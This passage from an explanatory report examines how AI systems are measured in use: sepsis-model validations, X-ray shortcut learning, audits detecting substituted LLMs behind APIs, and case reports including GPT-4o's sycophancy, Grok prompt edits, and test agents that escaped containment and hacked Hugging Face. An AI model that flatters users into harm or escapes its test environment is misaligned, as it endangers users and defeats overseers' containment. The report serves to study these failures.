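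The results so far do not show that explanations generally help or generally harm. Raees and Papangelis count seven studies in which attempts to improve reliance worked, five in which they made it worse and six in which they had no clear effect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) finds that the best form of support depends on the task, and recommends judging support by how well people recover from the AI's errors as well as by their confidence and trust.

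### From short tasks to months of use

These experiments isolate causes well. Researchers randomly choose who sees an explanation, give everyone comparable cases, and know the right answers. If one group accepts more wrong advice than the other, the explanation very probably caused the difference. Few workplaces could provide such clear evidence, because people there may not learn which decisions were wrong.

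The people and conditions in these experiments differ from those at work. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, and in seven the AI was simulated. The used-car experiment took a median of 17 minutes. Professionals know their field and may learn a tool's weaknesses over months, which could make them better at catching its mistakes. They may also be tired, hurried or used to the tool being right, which could make them worse at it. A short experiment cannot show which effect is stronger.

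Models also make mistakes far more often in the laboratory than in ordinary use. The used-car model was wrong in a quarter of cases and the review classifier in about a sixth, because researchers need enough mistakes to analyse. A radiologist whose tool misses one cancer in a thousand scans has much less practice at doubting it. Participants in the review experiments also learned after every case whether they had been right, while a judge or a recruiter may wait years to find out, or never find out.

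Longer studies can measure changes in skill that a single session misses. Koch describes a field experiment in which nearly 1,000 students practised mathematics over a school term. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 per cent better during practice than those without one, but 17 per cent worse on a later test taken without it. A version that made students set out their own reasoning before it gave answers largely avoided the loss. If professionals lose skill in the same way, they will become less able to catch a model's mistakes the longer they use it. However, the effect may be larger for students who are still learning a subject than for doctors who already know it.

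Evidence about working adults is less direct. In a survey that Koch cites, 319 knowledge workers described 936 times they had used generative AI. Those who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. These are the workers' own accounts, and they do not show whether trust reduced their effort or was simply higher on tasks that needed less thought.

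## Measurements of systems in use

To find out how often a model that hospitals or companies already use is wrong, somebody has to test it on real patients or real requests. Experiments with volunteers cannot show this. Outsiders have run such tests on medical models, on language models that companies rent out, and on models that anyone can download. Some of their results differ sharply from the suppliers' claims.

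### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's medical centre, who had 38,455 hospital stays. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random stay with sepsis scores higher than a random stay without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the AUC at Michigan was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of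 the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent, although it raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays. Only about 12 per cent of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

The two sets of figures differ mainly because they are based on different definitions of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of little clinical value. Under that definition, a model could score well by detecting signs that a doctor was already worried about the patient.

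An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model gives a score of 1 to every patient with an order for antibiotics and 0 to everyone else, and that 80 per cent of patients with sepsis have such an order, against 20 per cent of the others. A patient with sepsis scores higher than one without in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of pairs, and the two tie in 32 per cent. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, though doctors learn nothing new from the score. If only scores from before the order count, every patient has 0 and the AUC is 0.5.

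Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked for this effect in 77,582 stays at the same medical centre. They calculated the results three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
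| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row matters most for an early warning, because signs of treatment came before the patient met the definition of sepsis in 85 per cent of sepsis cases. On the scores in that row, the model did slightly worse than guessing. Doctors had ordered fewer tests by then, so the model also had less information, which may explain part of the fall in performance.

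Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that the model's data reflected clinicians' own suspicions. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the model in other clinical settings and reported benefits to patients. Both could be true, since an alert may prompt a busy team to act on a suspicion it already has.

Epic's sepsis model was opaque to outsiders mostly because it was proprietary, and its complexity did not hide this flaw. The first version was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors much as a simple scorecard does, and its inputs included antibiotics. Anyone who had seen the inputs and Epic's definition of sepsis might have suspected the problem without collecting any patient data.

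### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far, covering 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, the new version still reached 0.80 to 0.90, so at these hospitals it no longer depends mainly on the doctors' own actions.

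False alarms remain common. When the threshold was set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 in Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

The 60 per cent figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour. In Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases. If the model catches 60 per cent of the other 70 per cent, it catches only about 42 per cent of all cases.

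Many hospitals kept the old version of the sepsis prediction model after outsiders had shown that it worked poorly. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 125 organisations were using the old version in May 2025 and 78 were using the new one. By August 2025 the new version had reached 95 organisations with 731 hospitals, according to Wong and colleagues, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

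Dutta and colleagues also show how much a model's score depends on how it is measured. They ran the new version on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the results. Under three accepted definitions of sepsis, its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The score also depended on the mix of patients. About two thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, and very few of them had sepsis. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUC was only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, where those with and without sepsis are harder to tell apart.

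The method of counting can matter even more. The usual method takes only the highest score from each stay. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) applied it to 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston and got an AUC of 0.86. For patients who developed sepsis, they took the highest score from the eight hours before it began, a period that a nurse cannot identify in advance. When they instead judged the scores hour by hour, the AUC fell to 0.62, and the share of alerts that were right fell from 14.5 to 4 per cent, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

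Tuttle and colleagues used Epic's model without retraining it. Dutta and colleagues, who had retrained theirs, also evaluated individual scores and found an AUC of 0.84. Local training may account for much of the difference, although the two teams also averaged their results differently.

### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models to see what the models had learned. They tested a common method rather than a product in use at a hospital, but developers were proposing such models for hospitals at the time.

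The datasets combined X-rays of infected patients from one source with X-rays of uninfected patients from another. In one typical combination, the 408 infected images came from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 uninfected images came from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering on the images, therefore predicted the diagnosis.

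The models did well on new images from the same sources, because those images contained the same differences. On X-rays from hospitals in Spain, the models' predictive performance fell by half. It fell as much for simpler models, so the size of the network did not cause the drop.

To find the cause of the drop in performance, DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps, which often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. Such maps can mislead, so the researchers then changed the images and ran the models again. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the side markers of an infected and an uninfected patient. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size,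 and at most four had as large an effect on either image.

Testing a model at another hospital does not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, in images from hospitals outside their training data. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both the training and test hospitals, a model could use sex as a clue and still pass the test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance.

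Later researchers looked for the shortcuts in the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each respond to one irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can separate the infected from the uninfected images, a diagnostic model could rely on the same property. The method found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections may still contain other shortcuts, because a classifier that responds to sharpness will not detect a difference in lettering.

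*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review, made a year into the COVID-19 pandemic, that found a lack of models fit for clinical use. The paper gives shortcuts as a major reason. It adds that the problem is not limited to COVID-19 and that more data does not necessarily solve it.

### Testing which language model a provider runs

Customers usually reach a large language model through an API, an online service to which their programs send text. Several companies may offer the same model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that providers have a financial reason to run a smaller model than they advertise, or a compressed copy that stores each weight less precisely. Because models phrase their answers differently each time, a customer has to compare many answers statistically to detect such a substitution.

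Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out a method for models whose weights are public:

1. Choose 20 to 25 prompts. Collect about ten answers to each from the provider, and as many from a reference copy that runs the published weights. With 25 prompts, this takes 250 requests.
2. Compare the answers to each prompt in pairs, and count the positions at which the two texts match.
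3. Add the average match among the provider's answers to the average match among the reference answers, then subtract twice the average match between the two groups. The result is near 0 if both groups come from the same model.
4. Mix all the answers together, divide them at random into two new groups and repeat the calculation, many times over. The p-value is the share of random divisions that give a result at least as large as the real one.

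As a small example, suppose the reference copy answers "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", while the provider answers "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". Within each group, the two answers match in two positions. Between the groups, the four pairs match in 1, 0, 0 and 1 positions, an average of 0.5. The result is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. The only two other ways to divide the four answers into pairs give 0 and −3. The real division has the largest result of the three, so the p-value is 1/3, which is far too weak to justify an accusation. With ten answers on each side there are more than 90,000 possible divisions, so chance is a much less likely explanation if the real one still gives the largest result.

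In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the method detected compression, hidden watermarks and similar alterations a median of 77 per cent of the time. Gao and colleagues used it in the summer of 2024 to test 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. They flagged 11: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, one of Replicate's two and one of Fireworks' four. They flagged none at Azure, Deepinfra, Together or Anyscale. The paper discloses that its co-author Liang is a co-founder of Together.

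The test flags an endpoint when its answers differ from those of the published weights. The provider may be dishonest, but a software error or an undocumented setting could also cause the difference. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from the original about as much as a different company's model did.

### Watching for changes over time

A customer who only wants to know whether a model has changed can compare its current answers with its earlier ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this that is cheap enough to repeat every hour. Some providers return, along with each token, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. They average each token's log probability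 over about ten earlier replies and about ten later ones, then calculate the average size of the differences between the two sets. They also regroup the replies at random to see how large a difference chance would produce.

This method is needed because the numbers fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, partly because other customers' requests share the same hardware. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks of a model at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues.

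Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues followed 189 endpoints at ten providers and found 37 suspected changes. Six providers accounted for nearly all of them:

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |

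The rates for Azure and Crusoe are based on one or two events each, so their ranking means little. Overall, a customer of these six could expect roughly one change a year to a model that was supposed to stay the same. The change might be harmless, since new hardware or software can also shift the probabilities.

The method works only where the provider returns log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, did so. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a cheap test that does not need them. Leshin, Shah and colleagues also used only the returned text in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026). They monitored one model at several providers and found substantial differences in stability, both between and within providers.

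### Partial substitution and resellers

A provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model, which is harder to prove. Honest providers also alter a model's answers, for example by changing the temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are), discouraging repetition or adding their own standing instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusted two older tests, including Gao and colleagues', to tolerate such differences. With 200 requests, neither adjusted test could detect a provider that used another model for 10 per cent of them. Such differences may also explain why some of the 11 endpoints were flagged in 2024, because that audit compared each provider with the published weights under a single set of settings.

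The method in *API-TAIL* relies on a difference in pattern. An honest setting shifts all the answers slightly, whereas a substitute model produces a few that look very strange. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and runs a private copy of the advertised model over each answer, to calculate

*z* = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

The surprise of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the advertised model gave it, and the surprise of an answer is the sum over its tokens. The auditor next adjusts the assumed temperature until the 200 values of *z* add up to roughly zero, which removes any shift that affects them all, and then counts the answers with *z* above 3. If the values followed a normal curve, an honest provider would produce about 0.3 such answers in 200. Honest providers produce more in practice, so the auditor sets the limit for this count by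 running the genuine model under 16 to 19 different honest configurations.

The researchers tested the method on 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the model they advertised, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on each. To measure detection, they mixed in answers from cheaper models. When 10 per cent of the answers were substituted, the method detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never detected it in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform.

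An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges, but it requires the advertised model's weights, so customers of closed models such as GPT or Claude cannot use it. The study also does not show how many providers cheat, because the researchers created all the substitutions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* warns that if the test prompts look unusual, a dishonest provider can recognise them and send them to the advertised model, while sending everything else to the cheap one.

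The worst results come from unofficial resellers, which sell access to models at a discount or in countries where the developers do not offer it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of these services by sending specially designed questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed this identity check, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 per cent correctly through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through the resellers.

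Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint matching another model supports the suspicion of a swap but does not prove it, and that low accuracy could have other causes. They also do not extend their results to the other 14 services. The uncertainty alone still damages research published about "Gemini" using one of these endpoints, because neither the author nor the reader can tell which model produced the data.

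### A scan of downloadable models

Customers who download a model and run it themselves avoid these problems but have to trust the file. On 26 November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models from two sources, downloaded 2,428 times in total. The number of victims is probably lower than the title suggests, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and some who downloaded a file may never have run it.

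Five in 3.27 million is about one repository in 650,000, but this is not an estimate of how common backdoors are. The scan found malicious programs and instructions packaged in the same files as the weights. The weights were ordinary, and Düzgün, who also promotes a free tool for cleaning such files, says the tool removes the malicious material and leaves the weights unchanged. A scanner can find this material because it has no legitimate place in the file, whereas a backdoor in the weights consists of numbers among billions of others. The scan did not look for backdoors in the weights, so its result would have been the same whether all or none of the other repositories contained one.

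The count also covers only public models that were still online on the day, and only the kinds of tampering that the scanner recognised.

### What a measured rate leaves out

Unlike audits of planted flaws, measurements in use can show how often a model goes wrong in practice, though use itself may distort the result. An alert from the sepsis model may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues used those orders as part of their definition of sepsis, so an alert could make a patient more likely to be counted as having it. They checked for this and found that sepsis rates had stayed the same after the new version arrived. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians, but this meant they could not test whether alerts help patients. Neither study measured whether the model saves lives.

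More seriously, the same definition excludes patients whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated, so missing them does not lower the model's score. These are the patients whom an early warning would help most.

Causes are harder to establish than rates, and usually require an experiment or better access. DeGrave and colleagues could identify the side markers as a cause because they had the models and could alter the images. Kamran and colleagues needed the time of every order in the hospital's records. A customer who notices that a rented model has changed has neither the model itself nor the provider's records, and so cannot tell whether the provider changed the weights or only the graphics card.

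Measurements also reveal little about behaviour that nobody tested for, such as a backdoor. Tracking log probabilities offers some protection, because fine-tuning usually shifts all of a model's weights a little, which may change the log probabilities even for a prompt as short as the letter "x". The customer would then know that the model had changed, and roughly when, but not how. This method would not detect a backdoor added before tracking began.

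## Case reports of accident and abuse

People sometimes discover a flaw that no test was designed to find, because a model's answers seem odd or its decisions ruin them. Case reports trace one such flaw from its start to its removal, and often include the developer's explanation of why nobody caught it sooner.

### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. The update made the model sycophantic, so it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations to celebrate hunger and received them.

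OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update had passed through several kinds of check before its release:

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
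|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Did not stop the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Conversations with expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it slightly "off" |

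None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. When good scores conflicted with the unease of a few testers, the company relied on the scores, and later called this the wrong decision.

The update included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial with users measured the result partly by the same kind of rating. This was a weakness because a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would score well on those ratings.

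OpenAI's way of building updates may also have hidden the problem. Its engineers test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them. Suppose a frank answer earns 2 points more than a flattering one in training, and one change adds 1.5 points to flattering answers while another adds 1 point. The frank answer stays ahead under either change alone, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by half a point. OpenAI also tested the combined model, but its checks could not detect this kind of fault.

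OpenAI's explanation of the cause is tentative. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer account, published a few days later, says that several changes "may have played a part" and had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect. Neither account reports retraining the model without one of the changes, which would have tested the explanation. Outsiders still learned far more from the second account. Willison (2025), who had called the first "relatively thin", compared the second to a good engineering report on a service failure.

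Nobody could have found GPT-4o's sycophancy by reading its weights, but a direct test for it would have needed only black-box access. OpenAI promised to add such a test, to let behavioural problems block a release even when the scores look good, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes were not detailed enough. Better notes might have helped users identify the cause a day or so earlier, but they would hardly have prevented the release, because OpenAI did not know about the fault.

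### The Dutch childcare-benefits model

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of being incorrect or fraudulent. Amnesty International described the system in its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*. The model learned from past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores without being shown the reasons for the scores.

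Families under investigation could lose their benefit immediately. If officials found an error, even a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, they often demanded that the family repay everything it had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. Tens of thousands of families suffered in the wider scandal. Many fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

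Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no useful answer. The official handling a case could not have told them why the model had flagged it, and some parents who eventually obtained their files found many of the pages blacked out. Over several years, a lawyer for some of the families, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and a few members of parliament worked out what had happened. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, and later imposed a fine of €2.75 million.

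The model did not cause all of this harm. Officials and judges had read the law as requiring full repayment, and investigators pursued whole groups of families because they suspected the childminding agency those families used. A fully transparent risk score would not have changed either practice. But the model helped officials choose whom to examine, and a wrongly suspected family was given no reason that it could dispute.

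Disclosing the model's inputs would probably have shortened the case. As with the first version of Epic's sepsis model, a list of inputs was enough to raise concern, and nobody had to interpret the weights to see that it included nationality. Removing nationality might not have been enough, because other inputs can stand in for it, as district did for ethnicity in the lending example. Someone would still have had to compare how often the model flagged Dutch and foreign applicants who had made no mistake.

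### Edits to Grok's instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI runs a chatbot called Grok on the social network X. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even in reply to unrelated questions. The cause was an edit to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's message. xAI said in a statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, that somebody made the change without authorisation at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. In a part of the statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI also said that the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

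Grok replies in public, so many people could see the odd answers and compare them. xAI published its explanation the next day, saying that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. xAI did not say who had made the change, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* points out.

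In a similar incident in February, Grok had briefly suppressed sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. After the May edit, Grok also questioned the accepted number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI blames "unauthorized" system prompt change for Grok's "white genocide" outburst* (2025) notes that xAI did not at first make clear whether this had the same cause. The company later said that it did. An outsider would need the exact wording of the edit to judge whether an instruction about one subject could plausibly have affected Grok's answers about another.

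The opacity in this case came from secrecy, because a system prompt is ordinary text and anyone at xAI who read the altered version would have understood its instructions. xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public can comment on each change. It also promised new checks on employees who edit the prompt, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems miss.

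Publishing Grok's instructions makes it harder for xAI to change them quietly, provided that the published text is the text in use, which users of X cannot check. Publication would have done little against the May edit unless xAI's systems copied the running prompt to the public page automatically, because someone who evades internal review is unlikely to update the public copy. It also would not reveal a change to the model's weights. The monitoring team may be more useful against a clumsy edit like this one, which was noticeable because it affected unrelated conversations. An instruction that slanted only the answers to questions about South Africa would have been much harder to notice.

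### Agents that got out of their tests

In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, which runs a model-sharing site. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack*, published on 2 August, says the model did this on its own. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the incident "very weird and unprecedented".

Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents. Reuters, summarising a Bloomberg report on 4 December 2026, wrote that both companies had disclosed that agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, had escaped their test environments and hacked other systems. The European Commission was planning to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps that month. According to The Next Web, the Commission had asked them by mid-October how they contain and test their models.

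The tests found dangerous behaviour before customers did, which is one purpose of testing, but the test environments failed to contain it. A computer with no connection to the outside world contains an agent equally well whether or not anyone understands the agent. Opacity does, however, make it difficult to decide how strong the barriers need to be. If nobody can predict what an agent will try, the safe course is to assume that it will try anything within its ability.

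Opacity also limits how well an incident can be explained afterwards. A developer with full logs can list each step an agent took, but the logs do not show what in its training made it act that way, or how often it would do so again. The agent's written reasoning may help, but the experiments with hints showed that it can be incomplete.

A company can suffer this kind of harm even if it never chose to use the model, so care in buying and relying on models does not protect it. The company depends on the developer to contain its tests and to warn it promptly if containment fails. An intrusion at least leaves traces on the company's own computers, which give it some way to check the developer's account, whereas people who receive a slanted answer from a chatbot have no comparable evidence.

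### The Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began over terms of use, without anyone discovering a flaw in Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The military's terms of use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

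Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, set a deadline of 27 February 2026. Anthropic publicly refused the day before, and on 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which bars it from supplying the Department's sensitive systems. Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

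Hegseth relied on two laws with different definitions of a supply-chain risk, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | California trial court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
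| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Department, by two votes to one |

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, started from the undisputed fact that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks. The court added that these restrictions had more than once blocked requests from government users. It also said that a recent disagreement over whether the terms allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had left the Department unsure that the model would work when needed.

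The legal question was whether this counts as manipulating a product so as to "deny" its function. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something skilfully and "deny" to mean declining to grant it. Neither meaning requires a bad motive. The judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

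Anthropic answered that it had no back door into Claude and no remote off switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department cannot go on using systems "trapped in amber". On this view, the developer's influence over the model is a security risk even if the developer cannot change the copies already in use.

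The difficulty described in the reply is real for anyone who buys an opaque model. A customer can keep the version it has tested, but that version will fall behind, and its record is weak evidence about the replacement. However, every supplier of language models influences new versions through training, so the point also applies to Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic differed from them because it had refused a contract term and said so.

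Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the majority had taken "manipulate" out of context. The word comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, so she concluded that it must refer to deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She objected that, on the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction the Department considers unreasonable becomes a security risk. Whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or face the same designation.

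Her distinction matters for opacity because a customer can plan around a restriction, by negotiating or choosing another supplier, only if it knows the restriction exists. The majority's definition puts known and hidden restrictions in the same category, although only hidden ones exploit the customer's inability to see what the model will do.

**The California ruling.** Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) accepts Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the company cannot see, change or shut down a copy of Claude once the military has it. The copy's weights stay fixed. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, and the Department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. The government's record did not discuss this testing or explain why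 it would fail to reveal hidden biases.

The two courts also described Claude's restrictions differently. The appeals court stressed the limits that Anthropic trains into the model, while Lin found that the two disputed limits on military use existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. In one incident the government cited, Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned Claude's use in the military operation, but Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop that use, and its chief executive had told the Department that he had no objection.

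By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticized it in the press. Lin held that the designation was unlawful retaliation for that criticism. She also doubted that the fear of sabotage was sincere. Shortly before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a different law to declare Anthropic essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

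The appeals court saw no retaliation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority as pointing out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the Department had still awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. The Department acted against the company only when the negotiations broke down.

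Lin was right that the government had not shown why its own tests would be inadequate. The government could have made a serious case by citing the planted flaws that auditors miss and the proof that some backdoors are undetectable. But the same case would apply to every opaque model the Department might buy instead, so at most it would justify stricter precautions for all suppliers.

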